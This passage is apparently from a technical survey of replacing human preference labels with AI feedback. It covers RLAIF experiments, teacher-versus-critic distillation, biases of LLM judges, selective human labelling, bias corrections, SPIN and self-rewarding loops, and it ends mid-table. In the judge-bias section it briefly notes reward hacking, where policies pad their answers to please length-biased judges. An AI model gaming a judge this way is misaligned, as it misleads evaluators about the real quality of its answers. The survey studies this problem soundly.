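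Kandpal and Raffel deliberately set the rate low. They assume a writing speed of thirty words a minute, which leaves no time for thought. At their rate, the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce. One could instead object that their estimate is too high because it values a page of spam as much as a page of a textbook. One could also object that no developer would commission trillions of words at any price, and that it would train on less text instead.

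Kandpal and Raffel's estimate and Zhu and Kang's therefore measure different things, so it would make no sense to add them together. Zhu and Kang's total is money that vendors received, for work that mostly serves post-training. Almost nobody has paid the sum that Kandpal and Raffel calculate, apart from some licensing deals with publishers and social media companies, but they argue that developers should. Their argument doesn't help a developer choose between human labels, a stronger model and self-improvement, because all three start from a model that has already been trained on the text.

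## Experiments that replace human labels with a model's labels

Developers can avoid the price and delay of human labels by asking a language model to choose between answers. To test whether this produces an equally good assistant, they can train the same policy twice and change only the source of the preference labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) did this at Google with models from 2023 in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Anthropic had used AI labels in its 2022 Constitutional AI work but had not compared them with human labels. The models in these early experiments are long out of date, but later studies still build on the results.

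### The same policy with two sets of labels

The policy was PaLM 2 XS, the "extra small" model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and the labeller was the much larger PaLM 2 L. Lee and colleagues chose three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. OpenAI had already publicly released about 92,000 pairs of summaries labelled with human preferences, and Anthropic had released more than 40,000 labelled pairs of replies for each of the other two tasks. For each task, the team trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2 L's labels for the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

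The labelling prompt for summaries begins with instructions like those a human annotator would get, defining coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The post and the two summaries follow. The model first writes an explanation of which summary is better. The program then adds this explanation and the text "Preferred Summary=" to the end of the prompt, and reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token. The label is these two probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. It contains more information than a bare choice, since a probability of 0.95 affects training differently from one of 0.55.

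A model may favor whichever summary comes first, so the program repeats the procedure with the summaries swapped and averages the results. Suppose the model gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The label for A is then $p = 0.7$. If $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss for the pair is

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

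which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, here at a difference of about 0.85. That is the difference that 70 votes out of 100 human labellers would produce.

The team tried eleven versions of the prompt and compared the model's choices with human ones on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. When the prompt simply asked for the better summary, the model agreed with the human label 76.1% of the time. Adding detailed instructions and asking the model to explain its reasoning raised agreement to 78.0%. Worked examples helped only on the harmlessness task, where the best prompt included two and asked which reply was *more* harmful. On summaries, eight examples lowered agreement to 69.8%. Sampling sixteen explanations and averaging the resulting labels also lowered agreement, by roughly two to five points.

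Lee and colleagues measured the 78% agreement between AI and human labels only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. These pairs are probably easier, so the figure is hard to compare with the 73–77% agreement among the people who rated the original summaries. The team also used thousands of human labels to choose the prompts, and these count as external input.

### Results with human raters

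Three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of answers from the finished policies. They ranked summaries and helpful replies from best to worst. For the harmlessness task, they marked each reply as harmful or harmless, because many replies were equally safe and ranking them would have meant little.

| Human ratings | As measured | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
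| Summaries: human labels preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human labels preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels preferred to human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless replies: SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless replies: AI labels | 88% | 91% |

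On summaries and helpfulness, the measured differences between the two label sources are within chance. On harmlessness, the AI labels did significantly better.

The length correction matters because both trained policies wrote summaries averaging a little over 160 characters, against 132 for the SFT model, and raters tend to prefer fuller answers. Lee and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to predict choices between answers of equal length. The correction removed more than half of the advantage over SFT on summaries, about equally for both kinds of label. They acknowledge that the correction is only as accurate as the regression. On a fourth human preference dataset, from Stanford, neither policy meaningfully improved on SFT after the length correction.

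Reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels. On held-out human labels, they picked the preferred answer 74.2% of the time for summaries, compared with 79.3% for the models trained on human labels. The figures were 67.8% and 76.0% for helpfulness, and 69.7% and 72.1% for harmlessness. Part of the gap is expected, because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels.

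The gap evidently didn't carry over to the policies, and a further experiment suggests that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. The team trained two summary policies with AI labels from different prompts. One set of labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time and the other 78.0%. Raters preferred the policy whose labels agreed with people more often in 59% of comparisons, even though its reward model was less accurate, at 74.2% against 77.9%. The experiment compared only two policies, so the result is tentative.

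It is unclear why AI labels did twelve points better than human labels on harmlessness. Anthropic's annotators produced the human labels by comparing pairs of replies, while Google's raters judged each reply by itself and may have had different ideas of harm. PaLM 2 L's labels may have been closer to the Google raters' standard.

Lee and colleagues found no gain from training a summary reward model on human and AI labels together. Raters preferred the resulting policy to SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone. When the two policies were compared directly, raters preferred the mixed-label one 48% of the time. Neither difference is significant. Lee and colleagues suggest that other ways of combining the labels might work better, such as collecting many more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels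 on the improved policy's answers.

Even the human-labelled arm used some AI feedback, because the team chose the final version of every policy by having a language model compare candidate versions with the SFT model and by inspecting about a dozen examples by hand.

### Whether the labeller has to be stronger

PaLM 2 L is much larger than the policy it labelled for, so the results so far could be due to distillation, in which the smaller model learns the larger one's judgment from its labels. To test this, Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 XS as the labeller. Raters preferred the new policy to SFT 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on PaLM 2 L's labels, a difference that could be due to chance. After the length correction, both rates were 59%.

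This is surprising because PaLM 2 XS was a poor judge, agreeing with the human label on only 62.7% of pairs. When the two summaries were swapped, it chose the same position again in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 L. Averaging over both orders probably explains much of the success. When a model picks the second summary both times, the averaged label is near 0.5, so the pair does little to separate the summaries' scores. If PaLM 2 XS matched the human label on half of such pairs, it must have matched it on about 79% of the rest to reach 62.7% overall. The same calculation gives about 84% for PaLM 2 L. On this rough estimate, the small model produced far fewer informative labels than the large one, but those labels were nearly as reliable.

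The labeller and the policy in that experiment were the same size but not the same model. Google had trained the labeller to follow instructions in general, while the policy had begun by imitating Reddit summaries. Lee and colleagues closed this gap on the helpfulness task, with a method they call direct RLAIF, or d-RLAIF. It uses no reward model and no preference labels. The labeller reads each answer during training and rates it from 1 to 10, and the program takes the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each:

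$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x).$$

If the labeller gives ratings of 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, the score is 7.5. The program rescales this to lie between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward. Because the labeller scores whatever the current policy writes, the method avoids the problem of a reward model going stale because it was trained on earlier answers. However, the labeller must run throughout training, and the team used the small labeller to save computing.

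On summaries, raters preferred d-RLAIF to SFT 74% of the time, and to the policy that had learned from the same labeller through a reward model 60% of the time. After the length correction, the figures were 65% and 56%. On helpfulness, the labeller and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, and raters preferred the trained policy to that checkpoint 66% of the time.

Imitation cannot explain that last result, because a model that trains on random samples of its own answers has, on average, nothing new to copy. The gain must have come from the ratings, so with a prompt describing what to look for, PaLM 2 XS could recognize better answers than it typically wrote. A labeller therefore does not have to be stronger than the policy. The experiment does not show how far a policy can improve this way. It covered only one task, and the starting model had never had any reinforcement learning,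 which may have left easy gains. The model also had outside help from prompts taken from Anthropic's conversations, its earlier instruction training, and a short description of good replies written by a person.

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) extends direct rewards with a method that derives the reward from token probabilities instead of asking a model for a rating.

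### Teacher and critic

In Google's experiments, PaLM 2 L only compared answers and never wrote any for the small model to imitate, so the results don't show whether labelling was the best use of a stronger model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute, studied this question in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call a model that writes answers for imitation a teacher, and one that chooses between answers a critic. Popular open models of the time had often been trained first with GPT-3.5 as the teacher, then with the stronger GPT-4 as the critic. Improvements in the second stage were attributed to learning from preferences, but that stage was also the first to use GPT-4.

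The team took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and used them to train open models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families in several ways. In one arm, the model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to every prompt. In another, it imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and was then trained with DPO on GPT-4's comparisons of answers to the other 90%. The team chose this split because, in an earlier test, imitating ten times as many answers had brought little improvement. In a further arm, the model imitated GPT-4's answers to every prompt, without DPO.

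Sharma and colleagues found that training on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's feedback improved most models considerably over training on GPT-3.5's answers alone, in some cases by more than ten percentage points. But training on GPT-4's answers alone worked as well or better for every model they tried. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4. The researchers conclude that the stronger model's feedback had mostly compensated for the weaker model's answers.

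Their explanation is that a critic can choose only among the answers it receives. With GPT-3.5 as teacher, each pair consisted of one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model in training, so no pair contained an answer from GPT-4. In the team's toy example with 100 possible answers, the teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Even after preference learning on 500,000 labelled pairs of its own answers, the student remains well below a model that copies the teacher.

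The KL penalty adds to the difficulty. Suppose the student writes an excellent answer once in a million attempts and a mediocre one otherwise, and the excellent answer's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of the excellent answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the student gives it only about 2% of the time. Even this assumes that the reward is accurate for an answer that hardly ever appeared in the training pairs. Preference learning can overtake imitation if the student's own samples sometimes include answers better than the teacher's.

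The model being trained also limits how much feedback helps. Mistral 7B and Llama 7B are about the same size, but after training on GPT-4's feedback, Mistral won 71.1% of its test comparisons and Llama 45.0%. The team then trained each model on the other's preference data to see whether Llama's answers had been too poor to learn from. Mistral still won 68.5% and Llama only 47.6%, so most of the difference evidently came from the pretrained models.

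These tests used no human raters. A model compared each policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. This evaluator was always the same model as the critic and used the same prompt, which should have favored preference learning, because the policy was trained on the same kind of judgments that later determined its score. It is therefore more impressive that imitation did as well or better than it would be with a neutral evaluator. But the setup may also have helped imitation. A model trained to imitate GPT-4 learns to write like GPT-4, and if GPT-4 gives higher scores to answers in its own style, the imitating model's score rises for that reason too. Without human ratings, it is impossible to tell which effect was larger.

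Sharma and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to human feedback, where earlier work has documented that preference training improves on imitation. They argue that people differ from GPT-4 because a paid annotator may lack the time, knowledge or incentive to write a detailed answer to every question, yet will prefer a detailed answer when offered one. Human choices can therefore guide a model toward better answers than human writers supply. Comparing answers also takes a person less effort than writing one, but a model has to read the prompt and both answers to compare them, which can take more computing than writing one answer.

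This changes how to interpret Google's 71%. The baseline was trained on summaries by Reddit users, and nobody trained PaLM 2 XS to copy summaries from PaLM 2 L. Copying might have worked as well as using the labels. For a developer with access to a stronger model and permission to copy it, imitation is the method to try first. This doesn't apply when the labeller is the policy itself, since there is then no better model to imitate.

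### Measured faults of LLM judges

Lambert reprints a standard prompt for LLM judges, with instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Researchers have still found that judges, including newer models, favor answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own writing.

Bias from the order of the answers is the easiest to deal with. Its direction varies between models. When PaLM 2 L chose the same position after the answers were swapped, it nearly always chose the first, while smaller models in the same family nearly always chose the second. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models that converse in speech, Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the answer in the top position by 4.74%, while human judges leaned slightly the other way. Judging each pair in both orders removes most of this bias but requires twice as many judgments.

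Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a preference for length, because the longer answer is longer in either position. The LLM judges in *MTalk-Bench* favored longer answers by 17.3%, and people favored them by 12.9%. People therefore shared most of the judges' preference for length, so removing it entirely would overcorrect if the aim is to reproduce human choices. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested recent judges that handle both images and text and found them even more vulnerable to wordiness than to order. A judge that favors length more than people do encourages models trained on its labels to pad their answers, a familiar form of reward hacking.

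LLM judges and people share other weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including one that looked for six kinds of bias and found signs of them in about 40% of comparisons. In another, fake references and rich formatting swayed both LLM judges and humans. Human raters are a weak safeguard against shared weaknesses like these, because a policy that learns to add impressive formatting could get higher ratings from both the judge in training and the people in the final evaluation.

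A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to measure, because a model that rates its own answers above those of other models may have written better ones. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out this problem in earlier experiments. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to use tasks with checkable answers. If a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong, quality cannot be the reason. The paper also collects evidence that the preference extends to other models in the judge's family and to models that behave similarly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies the bias on open-ended tasks, where no such check exists, and explores changing the style and the training data to reduce it.

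A judge can favor its own work without recognizing it. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites a finding that LLM judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text to which a model assigns high probability. A model's own answers are naturally among the text it assigns the highest probability. This could have affected the tests in which GPT-4 graded its imitators, and it is a greater worry when a model rates its own answers during training. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), LLM judges are now integral to training reward models, so these biases are a problem for training as well as for leaderboards.

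### Sending only some items to people

Because a judge's mistakes are systematic, many developers keep some human supervision to anchor quality, as Liu and colleagues observe. They then have to decide which comparisons are worth paying people to label. Liu and colleagues give one statistical criterion, which uses the reward model's predicted probability $p$ that people will choose a given answer. The information in one more human label is proportional to $p(1-p)$, and it also grows with the difference between the two answers' features. Since $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0475 at $p = 0.95$, a label on an uncertain pair contains about five times as much information as one on a pair whose outcome is nearly certain, other things being equal.

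*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), developed at Microsoft, uses a different rule, which picks out pairs that the judge has probably labelled wrongly. GPT-4o first labels all the pairs, and the team trains a reward model on those labels. The reward model learns the regularities in its data, so its scores will contradict a label that conflicts with most of the others. The program ranks the pairs by how strongly the scores support GPT-4o's labels. It keeps the labels at the top of the ranking and reverses those at the very bottom without human review. People label the pairs just above the bottom, where errors are common but cannot be corrected automatically. The team then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and repeats the process. It runs these rounds on a quarter of the data and uses the final reward model to label the whole collection.

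With human labels on 6% of Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy on new pairs rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%. With 7% of the Reddit summaries it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Those shares come to roughly 9,700 and 6,500 labels. Xu and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the results with the SFT model:

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue: wins over SFT | Summaries: wins over SFT |
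|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

For the last two rows, Xu and colleagues used the human labels that came with the data instead of collecting new ones. They trained a reward model on these labels and reversed those that differed from its predictions, which changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. The corrected labels served as the "human" answers throughout the experiment. The correction has some justification, since DPO did better with the corrected labels than with the original ones. But it also makes the task easier, because the method uses a reward model to recover human preferences, and the correction had already removed the preferences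 that were hard for a reward model to learn. Real annotators would often have given the original label, so the finding that 6–7% of the labels are enough is probably optimistic.

The table also supports Google's earlier result. GPT-4o's labels and the original human labels score almost the same on summaries and less than two points apart on dialogue. With about 4,000 test prompts, either gap could be due to chance.

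A further test suggests one reason why Lee and colleagues may have gained nothing from mixing labels. Using the weaker GPT-4o mini, Xu and colleagues ran five rounds with no human labels, and the reward model's accuracy on the dialogue data rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With selected human labels and the full method, it reached 87.7%. When they added the human labels without repeating them in the training data or leaving out the doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%, because the far more numerous AI labels outweighed the human ones.

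HyPER, a 2025 method described in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), chooses a mixture of human and AI labels by predicting how well a reward model would do with different ones. Its experiments covered reward models and choosing the best of several answers, but not training a policy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* proposes considering the preferences of different kinds of users when allocating limited human labeling, and trains the policy on the human labels and the judge's probabilities together.

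*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human labels as examples for the judge. For each new pair, the program finds similar pairs that people have already labelled and adds them to the prompt. Several strong models then judge the pair several times each, and the program combines their verdicts. Examples and repeated attempts had both lowered PaLM 2 L's agreement with people on summaries, so these techniques may not help every judge.

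### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

Instead of looking for individual mistakes, a developer can estimate how wrong the judge is on average and subtract the error. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for DPO. Suppose a judge has labelled a large set of pairs, and people and the judge have both labelled a small one. For any policy, let $L_{\text{large}}^{\text{AI}}$ be the average DPO loss on the large set, and let $L_{\text{small}}^{\text{AI}}$ and $L_{\text{small}}^{\text{human}}$ be the losses on the small set under each kind of label. The corrected loss is

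$$L = L_{\text{large}}^{\text{AI}} - \big(L_{\text{small}}^{\text{AI}} - L_{\text{small}}^{\text{human}}\big).$$

For example, a policy might have a loss of 0.50 on the large set, and a loss on the small set of 0.48 with the judge's labels and 0.58 with the human labels. The judge's labels understate the loss by 0.10, so the corrected loss is 0.60. When the answers in the two sets come from different models, the method also gives more weight to the human-labelled pairs that the large set's model would have been likely to write.

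The team tested this on summaries with a deliberately bad judge, a small Qwen model that they adjusted to favor longer texts. It agreed with the trusted labels only 63.1% of the time. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the trained policy's summary beat a reference summary:

| Share of trusted labels | Trusted and AI labels simply mixed | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
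| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |
| 100% | 81.6% | – |

With the correction, 10% trusted labels did about as well as 30% without it. But even at 30%, the corrected policy scored five points below one trained only on trusted labels. Claude Haiku 5.5, rather than people, supplied the trusted labels, and it also judged the summaries in the table. When a GPT-6 model that was not used in training judged them instead, the gain at 5% shrank to less than half a point, which is within the margin of error, though the gain at 10% was still about two points. The experiment is good evidence that the correction can shift a policy from one model's preferences towards another's. Human preferences vary more from person to person, so a small sample of them would give a noisier estimate of the judge's error.

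Noise is the main weakness of such corrections. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that if the correction has to be right on average, its random error cannot fall below a floor that depends on the number of human labels, except in a special case. More AI labels do not help. They therefore apply only part of the correction and accept some of the judge's bias in return for less noise. With a very large number of AI labels, the best share of the correction to apply is

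$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}.$$

Here $B$ measures how far the judge's bias shifts a training update, $n$ is the number of human labels, and $S$ is the part of the variation under human labels that the judge's labels do not predict. Suppose $B^2$ and $S/n$ are equal with 100 human labels. Applying half of the correction is then best, and halves the expected squared error compared with applying all of it. With 10,000 human labels, $S/n$ is a hundred times smaller, and it is best to apply 99% of the correction.

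$B$ is unknown in practice, so the program has to estimate it during training with the help of the same few human labels. Frankel and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ways of combining the two kinds of label when human feedback was scarce, on models of up to three billion parameters. Their largest preference experiment used UltraFeedback, whose feedback came from a model, as Liu and colleagues note, so the scarce "human" labels in that experiment were probably AI labels too.

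## Self-improvement experiments that start from human examples

PaLM 2 XS improved when it rated its own answers, but Google's researchers tested this on a single task. In January 2024, two groups built training loops in which each round starts from the previous round's model. One, at the University of California, Los Angeles, had the model compare its own answers with those in a dataset. The other, at Meta and New York University, had the model grade its own answers. Only the second group starts from human examples, though both say they do.

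### SPIN

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning. SPIN starts with a model that has been through SFT and reuses the examples from that training. In each round, the model writes its own answer to every prompt, and training teaches it to prefer the dataset's answer to its own. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. The method needs no labeller because it assumes that the dataset's answer is always better.

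One of the prompts asked how most commuters in Southampton travel. The fine-tuned model replied that 55% used cars and 23% public transport, and also gave figures for cycling and walking. The dataset's answer began with a disclaimer about lacking current data, then named buses. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer also began with such a disclaimer and described the city's transport without percentages.

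Let $y$ be the dataset's answer to a prompt $x$, and $y'$ the model's own. Write $\pi_t$ for the model at the start of round $t$ and $\rho_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which the round has changed an answer's probability. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(x,y) - \log \rho_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big].$$

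This is the DPO loss, with the dataset's answer as the chosen one and the model's as the rejected one. The loss for every pair starts at 0.69. If training makes the dataset's answer ten times as likely and the model's own answer a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49 with $\beta = 0.1$. Ordinary DPO keeps the reference model fixed, but SPIN replaces it with the latest model in every round, so the rejected answers stay up to date, although the chosen ones never change.

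Chen and colleagues describe this as a game between two versions of the same network, one round apart. One version tries to distinguish the dataset's answers from a model's, and the other tries to write answers that pass for the dataset's.

### Where the loop would stop

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN cannot improve a model further once the model gives every answer the same probability as the dataset does. At that point, for every pair in which A came from the dataset and B from the model, there is an equally likely pair with the sources reversed. Any change that lowers the loss on the first pair raises the loss on the second by more. If the model stays as it is, the loss on each pair is 0.69. If it changes so that the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 1 for the first pair, the loss there falls to 0.31, but the loss on the reversed pair rises to 1.31, so the average rises to 0.81.

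They also prove the converse, that if the model's probabilities differ from the dataset's, then for some value of $\beta$ a further change will lower the loss. Both proofs assume that some setting of the network's parameters can reproduce the dataset's probabilities exactly.

A second theorem gives the path. If every round finds the exact minimum of the loss, the next model satisfies

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

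where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the probability of the answer in the dataset. Take a prompt with two possible answers, and suppose that the dataset gives the first 80% of the time and the model only 20%. With $\beta = 2$, the model gives it 50% of the time after one round, 67% after two and 74% after three, and approaches 80%.

The actual experiments do not fit this picture well. Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ until the last round, when they raised it to 5. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so an exact solution would take the first answer from 20% to almost 100%, and the next round would take it back to almost zero. By this formula, the loop converges only if $\beta$ is greater than 0.5. The real runs probably stayed stable because each round ended long before the minimum, after two passes through the data at a low learning rate. The theorems therefore identify the loop's target but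 do not show that these runs were close to it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training toward a fixed dataset limits how much the model can improve, because the best possible result is a perfect imitation of that dataset.

### SPIN's results

Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Hugging Face had made by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations from the UltraChat collection. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same conversations and, from the second round on, also reused the previous round's pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard averages scores on six tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to conversational questions out of 10.

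| Model | Leaderboard average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (mathematics) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 58.14 | 43.73 | 26.76 | 5.94 |
| SPIN, one round | 60.80 | 49.18 | 35.10 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 62.12 | 55.17 | 35.78 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, three rounds | 62.97 | 54.91 | 38.06 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, four rounds | 63.16 | 54.90 | 38.97 | – |
| DPO on 62,000 preference labels | 61.31 | 55.19 | 33.43 | – |
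| SPIN, four rounds, then DPO | 64.05 | 60.07 | 37.98 | – |

The model had already learned from these examples, and another pass of ordinary SFT on them lowered its average score to 57.23. So the improvement came from contrasting the examples with the model's own answers, which trains the model away from those answers. Each round added less than the one before, and the fourth added only 0.19 points.

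In its second round, SPIN overtook a DPO model that had started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from about 62,000 additional preference labels, which SPIN did not use. Most of SPIN's final lead comes from mathematics and from ARC, a test of science questions. The labels look more useful on MT-Bench. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 7.34 for its own model, trained with DPO on these labels, compared with SPIN's best of 6.78, although the two teams ran the test separately. DPO also raised the average score when applied after four rounds of SPIN, so the labels must have contained something that the dataset's answers did not.

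### Who wrote the answers

Chen and colleagues mention, when describing the experiment, that the UltraChat conversations came from OpenAI's Turbo interfaces. Yet they call the dataset's answers human throughout their paper. They say SPIN unlocks the full value of human-annotated data and needs no feedback from a stronger model.

In *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) generated the UltraChat conversations with two copies of ChatGPT, one playing the user and the other replying. ChatGPT also proposed most of the topics and opening questions. People contributed the instructions for the two copies, some lists and templates, and passages from the web for ChatGPT to summarize or rewrite. Tunstall and colleagues, who trained on the same conversations, identify the ChatGPT model as GPT-3.5-Turbo and describe their whole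 procedure as distillation. They had to remove replies in which the assistant said it had no personal experiences when asked how to clean a car. The admission in the Southampton answer also originated with ChatGPT.

The best SPIN could do in this experiment was therefore to reproduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to these prompts perfectly. It distilled the stronger model better than SFT alone did. The dataset's answers were more than seed data, because they served as the target in every round. The experiment fails the strict test for self-improvement, although the same method would pass with answers that people had written.

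In the comparison with DPO, both models learned from a stronger one, since GPT-4 had produced DPO's 62,000 labels. The experiment therefore compared further use of GPT-3.5's answers with new judgments from GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues had found that a stronger model's answers were at least as useful as its feedback. SPIN's leaderboard scores fit that finding, but they don't show whether a model can do without human labels or a teacher.

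SPIN does not always help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran it with a different set of target answers as a baseline for their own method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, one of their starting models had a length-corrected win rate of 8.73%. The rate fell to 5.63% after one round of SPIN and was 7.09% after two. If a dataset's answers are no better than the model's own, training the model to prefer them can make it worse.

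### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta (2024) removed the need for a target answer. They trained one model both to answer prompts and to grade answers, then trained it on its own grades. They started with the pretrained Llama 2 70B model and Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked.

Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 top-ranked human answers from Open Assistant as examples of how to respond. Open Assistant contains rankings but no written judgments, so they had the model write the examples of how to grade. They fine-tuned it on the 3,200 answers, then asked it to grade other human answers with a short justification and a score out of 5. They kept a judgment only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings did. They also discarded some that gave a 4, a very common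 score, which left 1,630 judgments.

Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained model on both sets. Each round of self-training went as follows:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the style of the Open Assistant ones.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded each answer three times, and the program averaged the scores.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. If all four had the same score, the program dropped the prompt.
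5. The model trained on the pairs with DPO.

For example, if four answers had average scores of 4.33, 4.00, 3.33 and 3.00, the first and last would form a pair and the program would ignore the other two. The first round of DPO used 3,964 such pairs and the second 6,942. Yuan and colleagues count the initial fine-tuning as an iteration, so their "three iterations" include only two rounds of self-training.

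| | After fine-tuning on the examples | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average length of those answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement of its grades with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

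The model's win rate doubled, placing it above the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard at the time. But its answers also became more than twice as long, and GPT-4, which judged the comparisons, tends to favor longer answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found a growing advantage over the fine-tuned baseline. Human raters favor longer answers too, so this check only partly addresses the concern about length.

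The model did not improve at mathematics. Its GSM8K score fell by about two and a half points over the two rounds, and it showed no gain on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logic questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and they point out that Open Assistant contains few reasoning problems. Another likely reason is that a reader can quickly see whether an answer is clear and complete, while finding a mistake in a calculation can require almost as much skill as doing the calculation. The losses on GSM8K, Natural Questions and ARC's harder science questions (about four points on the last) are an alignment tax that the headline win rate does not include.

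Two side experiments show that the loop depended on both the example judgments and the preference pairs. In the first, Yuan and colleagues left out the 1,630 example judgments. The model then gave nearly every answer a 4 and often failed to use the required format, so a similar number of prompts yielded only 541 usable pairs in the first round, and the later models lagged far behind. In the second, they dropped the preference pairs and fine-tuned the model on 11,254 of its own answers that had received a perfect score, which produced no improvement. Training apparently requires bad answers as well as good ones, as it did in SPIN.

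The example judgments also improved the grading more than the loop did. They raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added another 3.0 points. The wording of the grading prompt mattered even more. When the model was trained on only the 3,200 answers, agreement was 65.1% with the chosen prompt, which adds a point for each of five qualities, and 26.6% with an alternative that described five grades as a multiple-choice question.

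*Self-Rewarding Language Models* does not prove that such a loop improves a model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives guarantees for a simpler version, in which the model writes no judgments and the reward is the log probability it assigns to its own answer.

### Outside help in the two methods

Yuan and colleagues used three other models. Llama 2-Chat wrote the prompts. To help decide when to stop training, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare the answers of versions saved every 200 steps on 253 test prompts. GPT-4 did most of the evaluation.

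| External input | SPIN | Self-Rewarding Language Models |
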